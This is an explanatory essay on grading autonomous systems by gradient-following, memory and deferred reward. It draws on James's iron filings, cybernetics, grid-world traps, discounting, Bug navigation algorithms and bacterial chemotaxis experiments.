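# Grading autonomous systems by gradient-following, memory and deferred reward

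## The three capacities and the question they answer

Grading autonomous systems by gradient-following, memory and deferred reward is a way to estimate how much an unfamiliar system can do by itself. The system may be a cell, an animal, a robot or a computer program. People who work with it need to know which parts of a job it will complete unaided and which parts need a person standing by. The grade is based on the system's behaviour: whether it moves towards whatever is better at the moment, whether its past changes what it does now, and whether it gives up a gain now for a larger one later. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) uses the word "goal" for the things an engineer need not micromanage because the system takes care of them. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and his collaborators have done much of the recent work on this kind of grading.

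### A ball, a thermostat and a mouse

A ball on a hillside rolls down until it reaches a hollow and stays there, even if a much deeper valley lies beyond the next rise. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off when it is warmer. A mouse that has found its way into a pantry comes back night after night, and if someone blocks the hole, it looks for another. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* opens with the mouse and uses "agency" to mean pursuing goals autonomously over extended periods.

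An agent, in the broader sense that grading needs, is a system that acts to bring about some states rather than others. A goal is a state that the system tends to reach, and to return to after a disturbance. Neither word implies a conscious purpose. The thermostat is an agent whose goal is the set temperature, and if someone opens a window, it works to bring the room back to that temperature. The ball is harder to classify, because it also rolls back when nudged up the side of its hollow. But it senses nothing and puts in no energy, so it hardly acts at all. Levin and Resnik make a similar distinction. They require at least two properties, which a thermostat has and a chunk of granite lacks: persistence (the system keeps working towards the goal despite difficulties) and plasticity (it can reach the goal from different starting points, and the goal itself is open to change).

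Autonomy is how much a system gets done towards a goal without outside correction. A thermostat has a lot of autonomy in controlling the temperature of one room, but none when the boiler breaks. Theoretical biologists often use the word differently, for an organisation that maintains itself, and by that standard a thermostat has no autonomy. *A Matter of Time* (2026) follows the biologists' usage, distinguishes autonomy from goal-directedness, and contrasts both with a machine whose designer has assigned its goal.

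A problem space is the set of states a system can be in and the moves between them. The idea comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem solving. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) summarises their view of problem solving as a search for a path from an initial state to a goal state, using a set of operators. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, add a notion of distance between states, so the space need not be physical. One of their examples is the planarian flatworm. In a solution of barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells, the worm's head degenerates, and the tail then grows a new head that barium does not harm. Only a handful of genes differ in activity between the old head and the new one, and wild planarians never encounter barium. Fields and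 Levin describe this as finding a way through the space of possible patterns of gene activity, though they do not know how the worm does it.

The ball's hollow is a local optimum, a state from which any one step leads somewhere worse, although better states exist further away. Whether a state is a trap depends on the moves available, since a ball that could hop would easily leave a shallow hollow. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) defines intelligence as competence at reaching desirable regions of any space without getting stuck in local minima.

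### What each capacity is

Gradient-following means moving in whichever direction a sensed quantity improves. The roundworm *C. elegans* does this when it steers along chemical gradients. A clock lacks this capacity because nothing it senses steers its hands. A gradient-follower needs to detect only whether the quantity is getting better or worse nearby, and because it has no other information, it stops at the first local optimum it reaches. A ball rolling downhill ends up in the same place as a gradient-follower would, but it doesn't measure the slope.

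Memory is any lasting trace of past events that changes what a system does when the present input is the same. A horse that has touched an electric fence avoids it afterwards, although the fence looks the same as before. A simple thermostat keeps no such trace of what has happened in the room. It responds to 17 degrees the same way every time, which makes it a reactive system, one whose action depends only on what it senses at that moment. Fields and Levin would qualify this, because a thermostat has to store its temperature setting, and they count such storage as a rudimentary form of memory. But the owner chooses that setting, and the room's past temperatures don't change it.

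A deferred reward is a larger gain that a system can get only by forgoing a smaller one now. The system must either wait or take a detour, which is a route that first increases its distance from the goal. A mouse takes a detour when it backs away from cheese behind a sheet of glass and goes round the end of the glass to reach it. The thermostat can do neither, so it keeps the room warm in the evening even if this uses up the fuel before the coldest part of the night. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, define delayed gratification by the detour alone, as the ability to go temporarily further from a goal in order to gain later. Levin and Resnik's definition also covers putting off present wants for longer-term goals, which includes waiting.

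An animal can be strong in one of these capacities and almost entirely lack another. For example, the horse avoids the fence, but that is not evidence that it would wait for a better meal.

### From James's filings to the cybernetic ranking

The contrast behind the grading goes back to the psychologist and philosopher William James, who compared iron filings with Romeo in 1890. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever, even though a short way round the edge would bring them to the metal. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo can try any number of paths to the same goal, while the filings have only one path, and whether it reaches the magnet depends on chance. In problem-space terms, the filings are at a local optimum, because each step sideways along the card takes them further from the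 pole.

James's other comparison is closer to an experiment. Bubbles rising through water into an upturned jar get stuck beneath its bottom, though a slight deflection at the start or a short descent to the rim would have freed them. A live frog in the same place also swims straight up at first, but then it explores, goes down, and comes out under the rim. This detour may not be planned, since James describes the frog as searching restlessly until it happens on the way out. He also reports the physiologist Friedrich Goltz's finding that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often escape too, which suggests that getting round a barrier may take less brain than one would suppose.

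James held that the mark of mind was pursuing future ends and choosing the means to reach them. Levin and Resnik take from him a definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and apply it to things James would have called mechanical. But several abilities can get a system past a barrier, so its success doesn't show which one it used. Romeo may get over the wall because he remembers a foothold from last week, or because he accepts a hard climb now to reach what is on the other side. He may also have blundered along the wall until he came to a gate. Testing the three capacities separately is one way to distinguish these cases.

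Half a century later, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) replaced the simple contrast with a ranking. The essay grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the essay central to the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The essay considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner structure.

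The classification first divides behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is passive when the object supplies none of the energy itself, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird, and active when it does. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this test, but a clock does not, although its maker had a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. Purposeful behaviour is divided by whether it uses feedback. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the strike, whereas a machine homing on a moving light can correct its course all the way (and may still miss, if each correction overshoots by more than the last). Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.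 Predictive behaviour is ordered by how many paths must be foreseen. The cat foresees one path, a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee two, and an archer more.

The amoeba's class corresponds closely to gradient-following. Rosenblueth and colleagues also put the trailing bloodhound there and attribute this to its sense of smell, since the dog can judge distance from the strength of a scent but gets no moving path to extrapolate. This matters for test design because an animal may fail for lack of the right sense even when its nervous system could handle the task.

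Memory, however, has no branch in the scheme. Learning comes up only in a remark that a robot built at the time would have had little of it. Deferred reward is missing too, because the cat that cuts off a mouse heads straight for the expected meeting place and never has to move away from it first. The paper calls its divisions arbitrary and says that many other lines of classification would do, which leaves room for grading by the three capacities. It defends its own divisions partly on the ground that the predictive class suggests a series of increasingly complex tests.

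### Ability, permission and aim

Ability, permission and aim vary independently in both humans and machines, but people who assess machines often confuse them. A hospital porter, for example, may know how to give an injection, have orders never to give one, and have no wish to.

A system's permission to act depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, gives two examples. A system that can administer medication is not thereby authorized to do so in a clinic, and one that can run a warehouse is not entitled to the same freedom in a care home. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction between ability and permission into a company procedure at ExxonMobil. The procedure rates a software agent on one five-level scale for what it can do and on another for what it may do. The ability rating sets the maximum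 for the permission rating. Within that limit, the permitted level depends on the possible harm, who answers for it and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. Nobody can take back a command to a chemical process, for example, the way a programmer can reverse a change to stored code.

Some authors use "autonomy" to mean something close to permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision that the developer can vary while the agent's model, tools and surroundings stay the same. When autonomy instead means how much a system gets done unaided, it has to be measured, and nobody can simply choose it.

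Aim is what the system is trying to do, and its mathematical model differs from that of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard model of ability testing, in which the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. But too much of a tendency, such as risk aversion, can do as much harm as too little, so the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and scales the product so that its peak is 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that works. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain,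 a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The average values are $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the last, so both miss the best average without making any arithmetic error.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured tendencies in language models with deliberately easy questions, so that lack of ability would not explain the errors. Ability and tendency together predicted performance better than either did alone. Tests of gradient-following, memory and deferred reward measure ability, so they need the opposite precaution, which is to make sure that the system is pursuing the goal. For example, a mouse that ignores the cheese because it is well fed has not shown whether it can take a detour to reach it. Passing these tests also does not show that the system's goal is a good one, since a system can wait and go around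 obstacles to reach a goal that nobody wants.

It is hard to establish that a system has a goal. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish having a goal from behaving as if one had it. They consider something a candidate for having a goal only if it could maintain itself and reproduce when placed at random in its normal environment. Most organs fail this test, though a free-living cell passes. They accept that describing something by its goals can be brief and can suggest hypotheses, but warn that it may leave out critical details. Levin and Resnik use the less demanding criterion that a goal exists wherever the tools of goal-based science, such as control theory, give good prediction and control.

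For grading, the weaker standard of behaving as if it had a goal is enough, because a thermostat that meets it can be given the same tests as a mouse. It is harder to set aside Bourrat and Barron's other point, that goals are relative to a time horizon and that whether a system is a candidate for having them depends on its environment. A cheetah, for example, pursues prey over an afternoon and offspring over its life. A test result therefore means little unless the tester specifies the goal, the environment and the period.

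James inferred mind from the choice of means, but the three tests do not justify inferring consciousness. Levin and Resnik list consciousness separately from learning and delayed gratification, and say they have no clear view of how or why experience arises. Levin also ranks systems by the kind of intervention that changes them most efficiently, from rewiring to rational argument, but he confines most of his discussion to cognitive function. He thinks sentience is closely tied to goal-directed activity, and that outside observation can reveal only some aspects of sentience. For example, an observer can see James's frog get out from under the jar by going down first, without knowing whether needing air felt like anything to the frog.

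## Working out which capacities a task requires

A tester should work out which capacities a task requires before giving it to any system. Otherwise, the tester can easily attribute a success or failure to the wrong capacity. The analysis needs only pencil and paper, and can be illustrated with a small grid.

### A trap on a grid

An agent starts at (0,0) and food lies at (6,0). A wall fills the column x = 3 from y = −2 to y = 2. An arm extends from each end of the wall back to x = 1, forming a cup that opens towards the agent. In this plan, S marks the start, X a wall cell, F the food and T the dead end.

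```
y =  3    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
y =  2    .  X  X  X  .  .  .
y =  1    .  .  .  X  .  .  .
y =  0    S  .  T  X  .  .  F
y = -1    .  .  .  X  .  .  .
y = -2    .  X  X  X  .  .  .
y = -3    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
    x =   0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

The agent moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. It senses which of those four neighbours smells more strongly of food than its own cell, and which of the eight cells around it are blocked. It does not know its coordinates. The smell passes through the wall as if through wire mesh, and it weakens with every step of distance from the food, counted as though the wall were not there. (With a solid wall the smell would have to drift round the arms, and an agent that followed it might well find its way out.)

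A gradient-follower moves to a free neighbouring cell if the food smells stronger there. It goes from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (2,0), reducing its distance from the food from 6 to 4. The next cell east is a wall, and the three free neighbours are each five steps from the food, so it stops at a local optimum, like James's filings pressed against the card.

Suppose someone pushes the system back to (1,0). The smell is stronger to the east and nothing around it is blocked, just as on the way in. A reactive system must therefore do the same thing again and return to (2,0). Pushing it all the way back to the start would not help, because it senses the same things at (0,0) as at (1,0).

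### One stored bit

A single stored bit breaks the tie. The agent sets the bit to 1 when no free neighbour smells stronger, to record that it is now following the wall. At (1,0), the agent goes east if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it goes north until it touches the wall, then keeps the wall on its right.

From the dead end, this takes the agent north to (2,1), west beneath the arm to (0,1), north to (0,3), east along the top to (4,3), and down the far side to the food. The trip takes 14 steps, the fewest possible from (2,0). The distance from the food rises from 4 to 9 over the first five steps, then falls.

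The harder problem is when to set the bit back to 0. If the agent resets it as soon as a stronger-smelling neighbouring cell is free, it does so at (2,1), after one step, and walks back into the dead end. Waiting until the wall is immediately to its west works on this grid, because that first happens at (4,2), on the food's side. But a designer who writes in that rule is using knowledge of the grid's layout.

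A designer who has seen the plan can leave out the bit of memory. A reactive agent can reach the food if it goes north whenever the smell is stronger only to the east and nothing is blocked. It avoids the cup by going north to (0,3), east to (6,3) and south to the food, which takes 12 steps. On that route, it never gets the same sensor readings in two cells that require different moves. Whether the task needs memory therefore depends partly on whether the same rule must also work for walls the designer has never seen. The memory can also be outside the agent. For example, a slime mould escapes from a U-shaped trap by avoiding its own trail.

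A better sense can also replace the bit. If the agent could sense the true walking distance to the food, it would read 14 at the dead end, 13 at (1,0) and 12 at the start, and plain gradient-following would lead it out. *Direct Approach or Detour* (Tjøstheim, Johansson and Balkenius, 2021) describes a simulated agent with something like this sense, facing a V-shaped barrier with the goal visible behind it. The agent could either head for the goal or follow a gradient computed from a map of all the obstacles. Although the gradient gave it the way round from the start, it could still lose time pushing at the barrier. In the simplest version of the network, the median time in front of the barrier was 12.4 seconds when contact with it did not suppress the direct approach, and 4.5 seconds with full suppression. An agent may therefore fail a detour task because it cannot suppress the direct approach,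 even though it has all the information it needs.

### A crumb at the dead end

We can extend the task by adding a crumb worth 1 at (2,0), which ends the trial if eaten, and making the food at (6,0) a meal worth 4. The agent can't use the stored bit to decide whether to eat the crumb, because that depends on how much a reward is worth when it comes 14 steps later.

The standard way to express this is exponential discounting. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward R that arrives after n steps is worth γⁿR now. The agent should leave the crumb if

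4γ¹⁴ > 1, that is, γ > (1/4)^(1/14) ≈ 0.906.

At γ = 0.90, the meal is worth 4 × 0.229 = 0.92 at the dead end, and the agent eats the crumb. At γ = 0.95, it is worth 4 × 0.488 = 1.95, and the agent leaves. In general, the agent passes up a small immediate reward r for a larger reward R after n steps when γ is above (r/R)^(1/n). This threshold rises towards 1 as the delay grows.

An agent with γ = 0.90 that eats the crumb is choosing the option it values more. If the meal's reward is raised from 4 to 5, the same agent leaves, because the meal's discounted value is now 5 × 0.229 = 1.14. A tester should therefore vary the sizes of the rewards before concluding that a system can't wait at all.

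Where the agent decides also matters. From the start, the crumb is 2 steps away and the meal is 16 steps away through the dead end. Both values shrink by the same factor, γ², so the threshold stays at 0.906. (Under hyperbolic discounting, which fits many animals better, the two values would not shrink by the same factor.) But an agent that knows about the cup in advance can take the 12-step route to the meal. It then compares 4γ¹² with γ², and its threshold is only 0.871. An agent with γ = 0.88 would thus pass the crumb by if it decided at the start, but eat it if it had already blundered into the cup. These choices are consistent, because in the cup the meal is two steps further away and the crumb two steps nearer.

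### Situations that look alike

The cells (0,0) and (1,0) are a mild case of a general problem that roboticists call perceptual aliasing or hidden state, in which two situations give the same sensations but may require different actions. A reactive system follows a memoryless policy, which assigns an action to each sensation, so it has to treat the two situations alike.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. The correct action differs between the states, but the states look identical to the agent. An agent that always takes the same action therefore receives R at most once and −R at every step afterwards.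 With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its discounted total is at best 1 − 9 = −8, whereas an agent that could see the state would receive R at every step, for a total of 10. The gap grows in proportion to R, so there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by confusing just two states.

Tossing a coin at every step gives an expected total of 0, which beats every fixed rule. Alternating the two actions does even better, because at worst the agent loses once and then always wins, for a total of −1 + 9 = 8. But to alternate, the agent must remember its last action, or at least whether the step is odd or even.

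Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) gives a more everyday example. A robot going from an office to a printer may end up in either of two places that look like "hall" but need different moves. With a fixed memoryless rule, the robot takes infinitely many steps on average, because it never gets out of one of the two places. The best random rule is to go east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.6, and west otherwise. Even the best memoryless rule can perform very badly. Littman proved in 1994 that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is quick on every large task.

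Random moves can therefore substitute for memory, but how well this works depends on the trap. Suppose the agent at (2,0) ignores the smell for five moves and picks each direction at random. Only six of the 1,024 possible sequences end at an outer corner of the cup, (0,3) or (0,−3). At those corners the smell is equally strong to the east and back towards the mouth, so half of the agents that reach them would go back in. The five random moves therefore free the agent about once in 340 tries. The agent also needs memory to count the five moves. Without any memory, it would have to add randomness to all its moves, including those that were already right.

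None of this applies if the agent can sense everything relevant about its situation. Every finite task of that kind has an optimal policy that is both fixed and memoryless, a standard result on which Singh and colleagues rely. Situations that look alike to the agent don't always do harm either, as the 12-step route round the cup illustrates. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable domains, and *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* describes a learning algorithm that efficiently found the best fixed memoryless policies for several standard test problems. The harm arises when two situations that feel the same need different moves, so a tester has to check for this along the routes that would get the agent to its goal.

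### How little memory guarantees arrival

The one-bit agent gets out of this cup, but its rule for clearing the bit was designed for this cup. The Bug algorithms used in robotics are a general solution. They steer a robot to a known target among unknown obstacles. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) traces them back to maze-solving methods, including the Pledge algorithm. In that algorithm, the agent chooses a heading, follows any wall it hits, and keeps a running total of how far it has turned. It leaves the wall when the total returns to zero. This gets it out of mazes where a plain wall-follower would circle forever, but it may miss a goal that stands in the open because it has no information about the goal's location.

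Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, asked how little knowledge and memory would guarantee that a robot reaches its target. Their robot is a point on a plane. It knows its own coordinates and those of the target, notices an obstacle only on touching it, and can store a few computer words. The obvious rule, to follow an obstacle's edge until the way to the target is free, fails in traps such as the cup because the way looks free too soon. McGuire and colleagues call this rule Com, for "common sense".

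Under Bug1, a more cautious algorithm, the robot heads straight for the target until it hits an obstacle, then walks all the way round it. As it goes, it keeps three things in memory: the point on the edge nearest the target, the distance walked since the hit, and the distance walked since that nearest point. When it gets back to where it hit the obstacle, it takes the shorter way round to the nearest point and leaves from there. Each departure point is closer to the target than the last, so the robot never meets the same obstacle twice. Since only finitely many obstacles lie within range, it reaches the target if a route exists. If the straight line from the nearest point to the target leads into the obstacle, there is no route, and the robot stops.

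In Bug2, a riskier strategy, the robot follows the straight line from start to target. When it hits an obstacle, it follows the edge until it reaches a point on that line that is closer to the target than the point where it hit, and where the way ahead is clear. If it returns to the hit point without finding such a place, it concludes that no route exists.

Both methods have an upper bound on path length. D is the straight-line distance from start to target. Σp is the total perimeter of the obstacles within distance D of the target for Bug1, or of those that cross the line from start to target for Bug2.

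- For Bug1 the path is never longer than D + 1.5Σp, because the robot walks round each obstacle once and then at most half-way round again.
- For Bug2 the limit is D + Σ(np/2), where n is the number of times the line crosses the edge of a given obstacle. In a maze-like obstacle n can be large, and the robot may pass the same stretch several times.
- If start and target both lie outside the convex hull of every obstacle (the shape of a rubber band stretched round it), Bug2's limit falls to D + Σp. McGuire and colleagues quote this as Bug2's maximum in general, but Lumelsky and Stepanov prove it only for this easier case.

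They also prove that no algorithm with such limited information can guarantee a path much shorter than D + Σp. In their proof, the robot starts at the closed end of a corridor that opens away from the target, and only the stretches of wall it touches count as real. The robot has to walk out of the corridor and then back the same distance outside it, which adds up to the perimeter of what it touched.

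Both methods can be run step by step on the grid, where the cup is 24 steps round and D is 6. A Bug2 robot hits the wall at (2,0) and follows it for 12 steps to (4,0), where it meets the line again. It reaches the food after 16 steps in total, against a limit of 30. A Bug1 robot walks 24 steps round the cup, then 12 more to the point nearest the food, which is also (4,0). It reaches the food after 40 steps in total, against a limit of 42.

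Extra memory can shorten the path. LaValle (2020) points out that a Bug1 robot that cannot recall the shorter way back may walk round an obstacle almost twice, so the 1.5 in the limit becomes 2. But the robot also has to know where it is, or at least its direction and distance from the target, and the agent on the grid knew neither. McGuire and colleagues ran several Bug algorithms through hundreds of simulated indoor environments and found that performance dropped sharply once the sensors became noisy, especially when the robot's position estimate drifted. An indoor robot without satellite positioning may need far more computing and memory to estimate its position well than to run the algorithm, which stores only a few words.

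### A checklist, and why it has no fixed order

For each task, a tester can ask the following questions before running anything.

| Question about the task | If the answer is yes | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Does some free move improve the sensed quantity at every point on the way? | Gradient-following is enough | No, it fails at (2,0) |
| Must the agent act differently at two moments that feel the same? | It needs memory, a better sense, or luck | Yes for an agent that has entered the cup: at (1,0), east going in and north coming out |
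| Does the best move lead away from the goal at first, or give up something the agent could have now? | It must be able to defer reward | Yes, for five steps, and the crumb adds a price |

If the task needs memory, we also need to work out how much the agent must store and for how long. In a maze from *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), the agent sees a cue, is held for 280 steps in a tiny space where it can do nothing, and then must choose between two places. It needs to remember only one bit, yet just one of the networks tested mastered the task consistently.

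*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions that show why a system need not master each row of the table before the next. A task's memory length is, roughly, how far back the agent must look to act as well as possible. Its credit assignment length is the number of steps it takes for the best action's total reward to overtake that of every alternative. At the dead end with the crumb, that number is 14, because an agent that eats the crumb is ahead for the first 13 steps. Credit assignment is part of learning, and an agent that someone has told about the meal doesn't have to learn about it. But the credit assignment length still measures how long the evidence for a deferred reward takes to arrive.

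Ni and colleagues estimated the memory and credit-assignment lengths of about thirty existing test tasks. Some required a long memory but almost immediate credit, and at least one required a short memory but long-delayed credit. They also built two versions of a T-maze to separate these demands. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which arm of a distant junction holds the goal, then walks down a corridor where every wrong step is penalized immediately. In the active version, the cue is one step behind the start, so the agent must first move away from the junction, and that move is rewarded only at the very end. Agents built on a small transformer, a type of neural network, solved the passive maze with corridors of up to 1,500 steps but failed the active maze at 250. They had more than enough memory for the active maze but had not learned to take the first step back to see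 the cue.

An agent can also defer reward without memory. If the agent on the grid has its coordinates and a table with an entry for every cell, such as "at (2,0), go west", it will leave the crumb and reach the meal without remembering anything that has happened to it. This holds if the designer wrote the table, but a table the agent learned is itself a lasting trace of past events. A tester who wants to separate the two capacities therefore needs to know whether the agent learned the table.

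In some tasks, one capacity depends on another. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated agents in a T-maze where the cue lies in a side room. Agents with perfect memory went to look at the cue and then walked straight to the correct arm. Those with a 70 per cent chance of forgetting went back to check it. Agents with no memory learned to skip the room and guess, because seeing the cue is useless to an agent that cannot remember it.

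## Testing whether a system follows a gradient

Once a tester knows that a gradient leads to the goal, they can test whether the system follows it. Movement towards the source is necessary but proves little by itself. A speck that approaches a grain of sugar in a dish of water may be a bacterium swimming to food or a piece of dust carried by a current.

### Ruling out drift

Four controls help to tell the bacterium from the dust:

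- In a uniform field, with the sugar spread evenly through the dish, a gradient-follower has no preferred direction. A current still carries dust the same way.
- In a reversed gradient, with the sugar on the opposite side, a gradient-follower heads the other way.
- If the tester moves the source partway through the trial, a gradient-follower changes course towards the new position.
- With its sensor disabled, the system should still move, but no longer towards the sugar.

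A current created by the source can go undetected by every control except disabling the sensor. Sugar water is denser than plain water, so a dissolving grain can set up a slow flow that is absent from a uniform dish and moves with the grain. A dead cell in the same dish would reveal the flow by drifting with it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem in *Barrier Crossing in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* by letting their attractant, a chemical that the cells swim towards, seep into the channel through a gel that blocked net flow.

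An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a system can fail to follow a gradient if its source moves too fast. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swam in a ring-shaped channel, 800 micrometres in circumference, while a wave of attractant travelled along it. The cells kept pace with the wave up to about 2 micrometres per second and fell increasingly behind between 2 and 8. At 13.3 micrometres per second, their average progress was about zero, although *E. coli* swims at roughly 20. Li and colleagues think the cells lag because they need time to adapt to a new concentration. A tester who had tried only the fastest wave would have wrongly concluded that *E. coli* can't follow a gradient.

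Disabling the sensor without changing anything else is difficult. Lecuit's lecture course *Cellular Motility* reproduces two swimming tracks from 1972. A normal *E. coli* made 26 straight runs in 29.5 seconds, while a mutant that does not follow chemical gradients made a single run in 7.2 seconds. Such a mutant would miss the sugar, but perhaps only because it hardly turns. It can be cleaner to leave the system intact and replace the attractant with a substance it does not respond to. Macnab and Koshland (1972) used the amino acid histidine for this in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, and the bacteria swam as usual.

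Another way to exclude drift is to control the system's path. *Bacterial Chemotaxis in an Optical Trap* describes holding a single bacterium in a beam of light and dragging it through fluid at a fixed speed. In uniform fluid, the motor that drives the cell's tail reversed regularly. The reversals stopped when the experimenters dragged the cell towards a pipette of serine, an amino acid that attracts it, and frequent reversals returned when they dragged it away.

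### Steering, turning and slowing down

Systems can gather at a source without detecting a gradient. If they move more slowly where the concentration is high, they spend more time there. Measuring their speed at several uniform concentrations shows whether they do this. Macnab and Koshland found that *Salmonella* bacteria swam at average speeds of 28.8, 27.2 and 28.8 micrometres per second in serine concentrations of 0, 0.01 and 1 millimolar, so slowing down can't explain why these bacteria gather where serine is plentiful.

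A system that responds to a gradient may steer, or it may only change how long it keeps going in each direction. Biologists think the large, slow cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* compare concentrations across their bodies and head for the stronger side. *E. coli* alternates between runs, in which it swims fairly straight, and tumbles, which point it in a new direction at random. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) uses a simple model in which every direction after a tumble is equally likely, and the cell makes progress only because its runs last longer when they lead up the gradient. A tester can distinguish the two kinds of system by recording the heading after each turn. A steering system's headings cluster towards the source, while those of a system like *E. coli* spread evenly and its runs are longer up the gradient.

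Most biologists call both kinds of movement chemotaxis, but *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* points out that "chemokinesis" is more accurate when a cell changes only its speed or how often it turns. To pass this test, a system must respond to whether conditions are getting better or worse, as *E. coli* does, rather than merely slow down.

### How a bacterium compares now with a moment ago

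Macnab and Koshland began by considering whether a bacterium could detect a gradient by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. In a gradient that bacteria follow easily, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell 2 micrometres long differ by one part in 10,000. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, a small volume near one end holds about 60 molecules of attractant, and random fluctuations change that number by about 8. A cell that compared its two ends at a single moment would have to detect a difference far smaller than these fluctuations.

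If the bacterium instead compared the current concentration with an earlier one, it could use the distance it had swum in between. To test this, Macnab and Koshland mixed bacteria from one bottle with fluid from another in about 0.2 seconds, so that the cells went suddenly from one uniform concentration to another. They began watching about half a second after the flow stopped. By then the concentration was the same everywhere, so a cell that compared only the concentrations at its two ends would have swum normally.

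After a rise in serine from 0 to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly, and for some changes in concentration this lasted as long as five minutes. After a fall from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled constantly, then recovered within 12 seconds. Mixing without a change in concentration had no effect, which ruled out turbulence as the cause. In a blind trial, two observers each correctly identified whether the concentration had risen, fallen or stayed the same in all 15 cases, which each would manage by guessing about once in 14 million attempts.

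In *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, Segall, Block and Berg (1986) measured how far back in time *E. coli* compares attractant levels. They tethered cells in place so that they could fully control what each cell sensed, then exposed them to pulses, steps, ramps and waves of attractant. The response depended on what the cell had sensed over the last four seconds. The most recent second counted positively, the three seconds before it counted negatively, and the cell responded to the difference.

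As a rough illustration, suppose both periods carry equal total weight. Their midpoints are two seconds apart, so a cell swimming straight at 20 micrometres per second compares places 40 micrometres apart. In Macnab and Koshland's gradient, the difference to detect grows from one part in 10,000 to one part in 500. They had suggested a memory of one minute as an example, which would have made the difference one part in 10. In practice, the cell rarely swims straight for four seconds because its runs last only about one second.

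The comparison works because one chemical change inside the cell is fast and another is slow:

1. When attractant binds to the receptors on the cell's surface, an enzyme called CheA quickly becomes less active.
2. CheA normally adds phosphate to a protein, CheY, which triggers tumbles. With less phosphorylated CheY, the cell tumbles less often and its run continues.
3. Two other enzymes, CheR and CheB, add methyl groups to the receptors and remove them. The number of methyl groups slowly changes until CheA is back at its usual activity, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again.

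Binding therefore reflects the current concentration, while methylation reflects that of some seconds ago. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes methylation as a molecular memory. CheA also adds phosphate to CheB, so the pathway's output feeds back on the methylation that adjusts it. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured an adaptation time of 7.4 seconds in 1 micromolar aspartate, another attractant.

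Mutants provide the best evidence that methylation does this job. Segall and colleagues tested cells with defective CheR and CheB. These cells responded to the most recent second much as normal cells do, but they did not compare it with the seconds before. After a small step in concentration, they failed to adapt for up to 12 seconds.

In the 1972 tracks, runs up the gradient were longer than usual, while runs down it were about as long as runs with no gradient, which seemed to suggest that bacteria respond only to improving conditions. Yet Macnab and Koshland saw a strong response to a sudden fall in concentration. Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010), in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion*, reproduced the difference in run lengths in a simulation with the same sensing mechanism for both directions, so the tracks can be explained without assuming that bacteria ignore worsening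 conditions.

### The memory that gradient-following can require

The bacteria in the mixing experiment have a memory. Two seconds after the fall in serine they were tumbling constantly, but after 12 seconds they were swimming normally in the same uniform fluid. They need this memory to climb a gradient. A cell moving up the gradient and a cell moving down it sense the same concentration when they pass through the same point, but only the first should keep going. Li and colleagues note that the two cells differ in methylation, which is why they tumble at different rates.

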